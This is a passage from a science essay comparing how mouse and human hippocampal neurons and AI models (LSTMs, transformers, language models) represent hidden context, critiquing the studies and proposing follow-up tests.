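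The principle is a much stronger claim if it describes a method, in which discrete states and the transitions between them are learned separately from what each state looks like. But most of the evidence for that claim is the order in which the representations of two stretches of corridor became distinct, and the match depended on how the researchers encoded the corridor. Nelson Spruston, the senior author, said in Janelia's account that the team is getting at the algorithmic level. That fairly describes the team's aim, but the comparison has so far narrowed the candidate algorithms without identifying the right one.

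Sun and colleagues think the clone model is well suited to planning and reasoning in AI systems. In an account from early 2025, Johan Winnubst suggested that lessons from the hippocampus might help language models, which then often failed at reasoning and long-term planning. Language models have since become much better at both, so any such lesson would now have to improve far stronger systems.

Networks without orthogonal states also predicted the corridor well, so the two-track results don't show that AI systems need such states. Orthogonal states might still help a network learn something new without disrupting what it has already learned. Sun and colleagues could test this by giving new cues to the LSTM they trained with a penalty on correlated states and to those they trained without it. If the penalised network learned the cues faster, as expert mice learned new cues faster than the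 original ones, AI researchers would have a reason to copy this feature of the hippocampus.

### From mice to people

In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (2024), Courellis and colleagues recorded single neurons in volunteers who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. During the recordings, the volunteers did a task in which the correct responses reversed without warning. A person who infers the hidden context can reverse every response after one mistake. The team turned recordings from thousands of neurons into geometric shapes, according to Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute.

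*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) uses the study as its benchmark and summarises the results. While volunteers looked at a stimulus, their hippocampal activity encoded the context abstractly. Before the stimulus appeared, it did so mainly in sessions in which the volunteers made the inference. This is stronger than showing that a decoder works, because the geometry varied with behaviour. But recordings alone can't show that the volunteers relied on this geometry.

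Other recordings suggest that human and rodent neurons may encode context differently. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) recorded neurons while people learned and recalled stories about particular people and places. They could decode which person or place a story involved, but not which story it was. Among neurons that had not responded initially, fewer than 1% came to respond to a person or place in one particular context. Splitter cells in mice show a similar dependence on context when they fire at one place on one kind of trial.

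In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients who compared pictures under different instructions. Of these neurons, 597 responded to the stimulus and 200 to the context. The two groups were largely separate, but their coordinated activity supported memory for items in context. Such separate groups would produce an abstract code like the one in the four-cell example. Human neurons can also mix variables. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) found neurons that mapped the positions of the player, the prey and the predator, as well as gaze, in a virtual chase.

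The difference may therefore lie in the tasks as much as in the species. A mouse spends days on one corridor, where its best strategy is specific to each place, whereas a volunteer may see many items in a single session. *Human hippocampal and entorhinal neurons encode the temporal structure of experience* used a task more like the mouse's. People viewed images in a complex sequence without being told its structure, and the population activity of their neurons came to resemble the graph that generated the sequence. *Neuronal Computation Underlying Inferential Reasoning in Humans and Mice* compared the species directly and found higher hippocampal activity during correct than incorrect inference in both. Because it measured blood flow in humans and CA1 spikes in mice, this is stronger evidence that the hippocampus has a similar role in both species than that it encodes information in the same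 way.

### Language models that infer a hidden context

Zeng and Wang gave a similar task to people and language models. Each session used four nonsense words, such as "baf" and "teq", and the participant answered left or right to each. A correct answer earned $25 or $5 and a wrong one nothing. After every 15 to 32 trials, all the correct answers reversed without warning. A participant who infers the reversal makes one mistake and then answers the other three words correctly, while one who relearns the words one at a time makes a mistake on each. Zeng and Wang classed a session as showing inference if accuracy on the first of those other words was significantly above chance.

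In these sessions, the accuracy of both people and models fell to almost zero at the reversal, then rose on the next new word to more than 90% in people and about 80% in models. The sorting guarantees part of this resemblance, because it kept only sessions that showed the recovery.

People made the inference in a larger share of sessions than the models did, but the comparison favours people. Zeng and Wang excluded 17 of 58 human sessions because overall accuracy was below 80%. Reversals came every 23.5 trials on average, so a person who relearns each word after a single mistake makes four errors per reversal and scores about 83%. Anyone slightly slower would fail the 80% test, while a person who infers the reversal scores about 96%. The filter therefore removed many of the people least likely to infer, whereas the models only had to score above chance just before each reversal. The commercial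 models, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, so their results may not hold for current models.

Zeng and Wang examined hidden activity in Llama and Qwen models, whose weights are public. Just before each new word, a decoder could identify the context with about 90% accuracy in sessions where the model did not make the inference, and about 92% in sessions where it did. The context information was therefore available to a decoder even when the model did not use it to answer correctly. The parallelism score differed more clearly, rising from 0.60 without inference to 0.70 with it. This score is the average cosine between the steps from one context to the other under different conditions, and it is 1 for the abstract four-cell code and 0 for the orthogonal one.

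They then trained the models in two ways. One was ordinary training on sequences from the task, with new nonsense words reserved for testing. The other left out word prediction and rewarded the model only for making the steps between conditions parallel.

| Open-weight models | Sessions with inference | Accuracy on the first inference trial |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.2% | 45% |
| Trained on task sequences | 76.1% | 77% |
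| Trained on geometry only | 43.2% | 63% |

The gain from geometry alone is the most interesting result, because it suggests that a network's internal organisation affects what it can do. But the training sorted activity by the true context, response and outcome, so it gave the models information about the hidden variable as well as a target geometry. The LSTM penalty of Sun and colleagues had the same weakness. Training a control with shuffled labels would help separate the two effects. A more direct test of whether a model uses its representation of context would be to shift its activity along the context direction mid-session and check whether its answers reverse.

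Even if a language model and a person shared an ability and both had an abstract code that supports it, they could still reach that code by different steps. The model's input contains every earlier trial with its correct answer, whereas a person has to remember them.

### A transformer's map

Sun and colleagues' small transformer represented near and far trials similarly in its last layer, but it may still have had a map. A readout can use a small difference between the two representations. Attention could also retrieve the earlier cue when the model reaches the reward zone, whereas a mouse can't look back at a cue on a wall it has passed.

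Researchers can test whether a transformer carries a state forward or goes back to its input. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested this in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, by replacing some of its internal states while it counted. For example, the model might read nine items, have some of its states replaced with those from a text with twelve, and then read three more items. It would answer 15 if it continued from the inserted states and 12 if it reread the original text.

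When the researchers replaced the states for the last eight items at any layer from 2 to 8, the answer always followed the inserted count. It never did when they made the replacement at layer 9 or later, and replacing the states for four or fewer items had no effect. The model kept a count, but the count was spread over several positions in the text, and intervening could change it only in the earlier layers. An analysis of one position in the last layer could easily miss a count like this.

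The same method would work on the two tracks. Researchers could insert the transformer's states for the three grey symbols from a far trial into a near trial. If the prediction at the near zone changed from water to no water, the transformer would be carrying the trial type through the grey symbols. If it didn't, the transformer would probably be retrieving the cue. Either mechanism could support a map of the corridor, but neither would show that the model can plan a new route, because the corridor has only one.

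### Drift and the context window

*(R)evolving Geometry of Condensed Generalized States in the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, presented at an American Physical Society meeting, compares the hippocampus with a transformer more directly. Sun and three co-authors fitted a manifold to activity from thousands of hippocampal neurons in mice on looped tracks with two task conditions. Its three main coordinates were position, trial and task belief. For each condition, the manifold is a cylinder. Activity moves around the cylinder as the mouse runs and drifts along it from trial to trial. According to the abstract, rotation and drift together let patterns from several places on earlier trials condense onto the pattern for the present place, in an effect described there as analogous to a transformer's context window, the stretch of earlier text the model can draw on.

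The analogy is reasonable to the extent that present activity in both systems contains traces of the past. But a transformer keeps a separate record of each earlier symbol and can choose among the records. If v₁ is the record of the last trial, v₂ the one before it and so on, the two kinds of memory are

fading trace: v₁ + a·v₂ + a²·v₃ + …

attention: w₁·v₁ + w₂·v₂ + w₃·v₃ + …

The fading factor a is fixed, whereas the weights w depend on which information is useful at that moment. With a = 0.5, the last trial always counts 16 times as much as the fifth one back. Attention can give that earlier trial nearly all the weight and the last trial almost none. Drift might also record only how much time has passed, not what happened on each trial.

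The first test would be to decode the type of an earlier trial from present CA1 activity, on laps left out of the fitting, after accounting for position and elapsed time. The original two-track task is poorly suited to testing whether the mouse uses this information, because the type of an earlier trial does little to predict where the next reward will be. In a better task, the reward location would depend on an earlier trial, and a cue on each run would indicate whether that was the last trial or the one three back. If CA1 works like a context window, activity after the cue should contain more information about the trial the mouse needs, and disrupting that activity should make the mouse lick in the wrong zone. If the activity always contained the most information about the last trial, regardless of the cue, a fading trace would explain the drift better.
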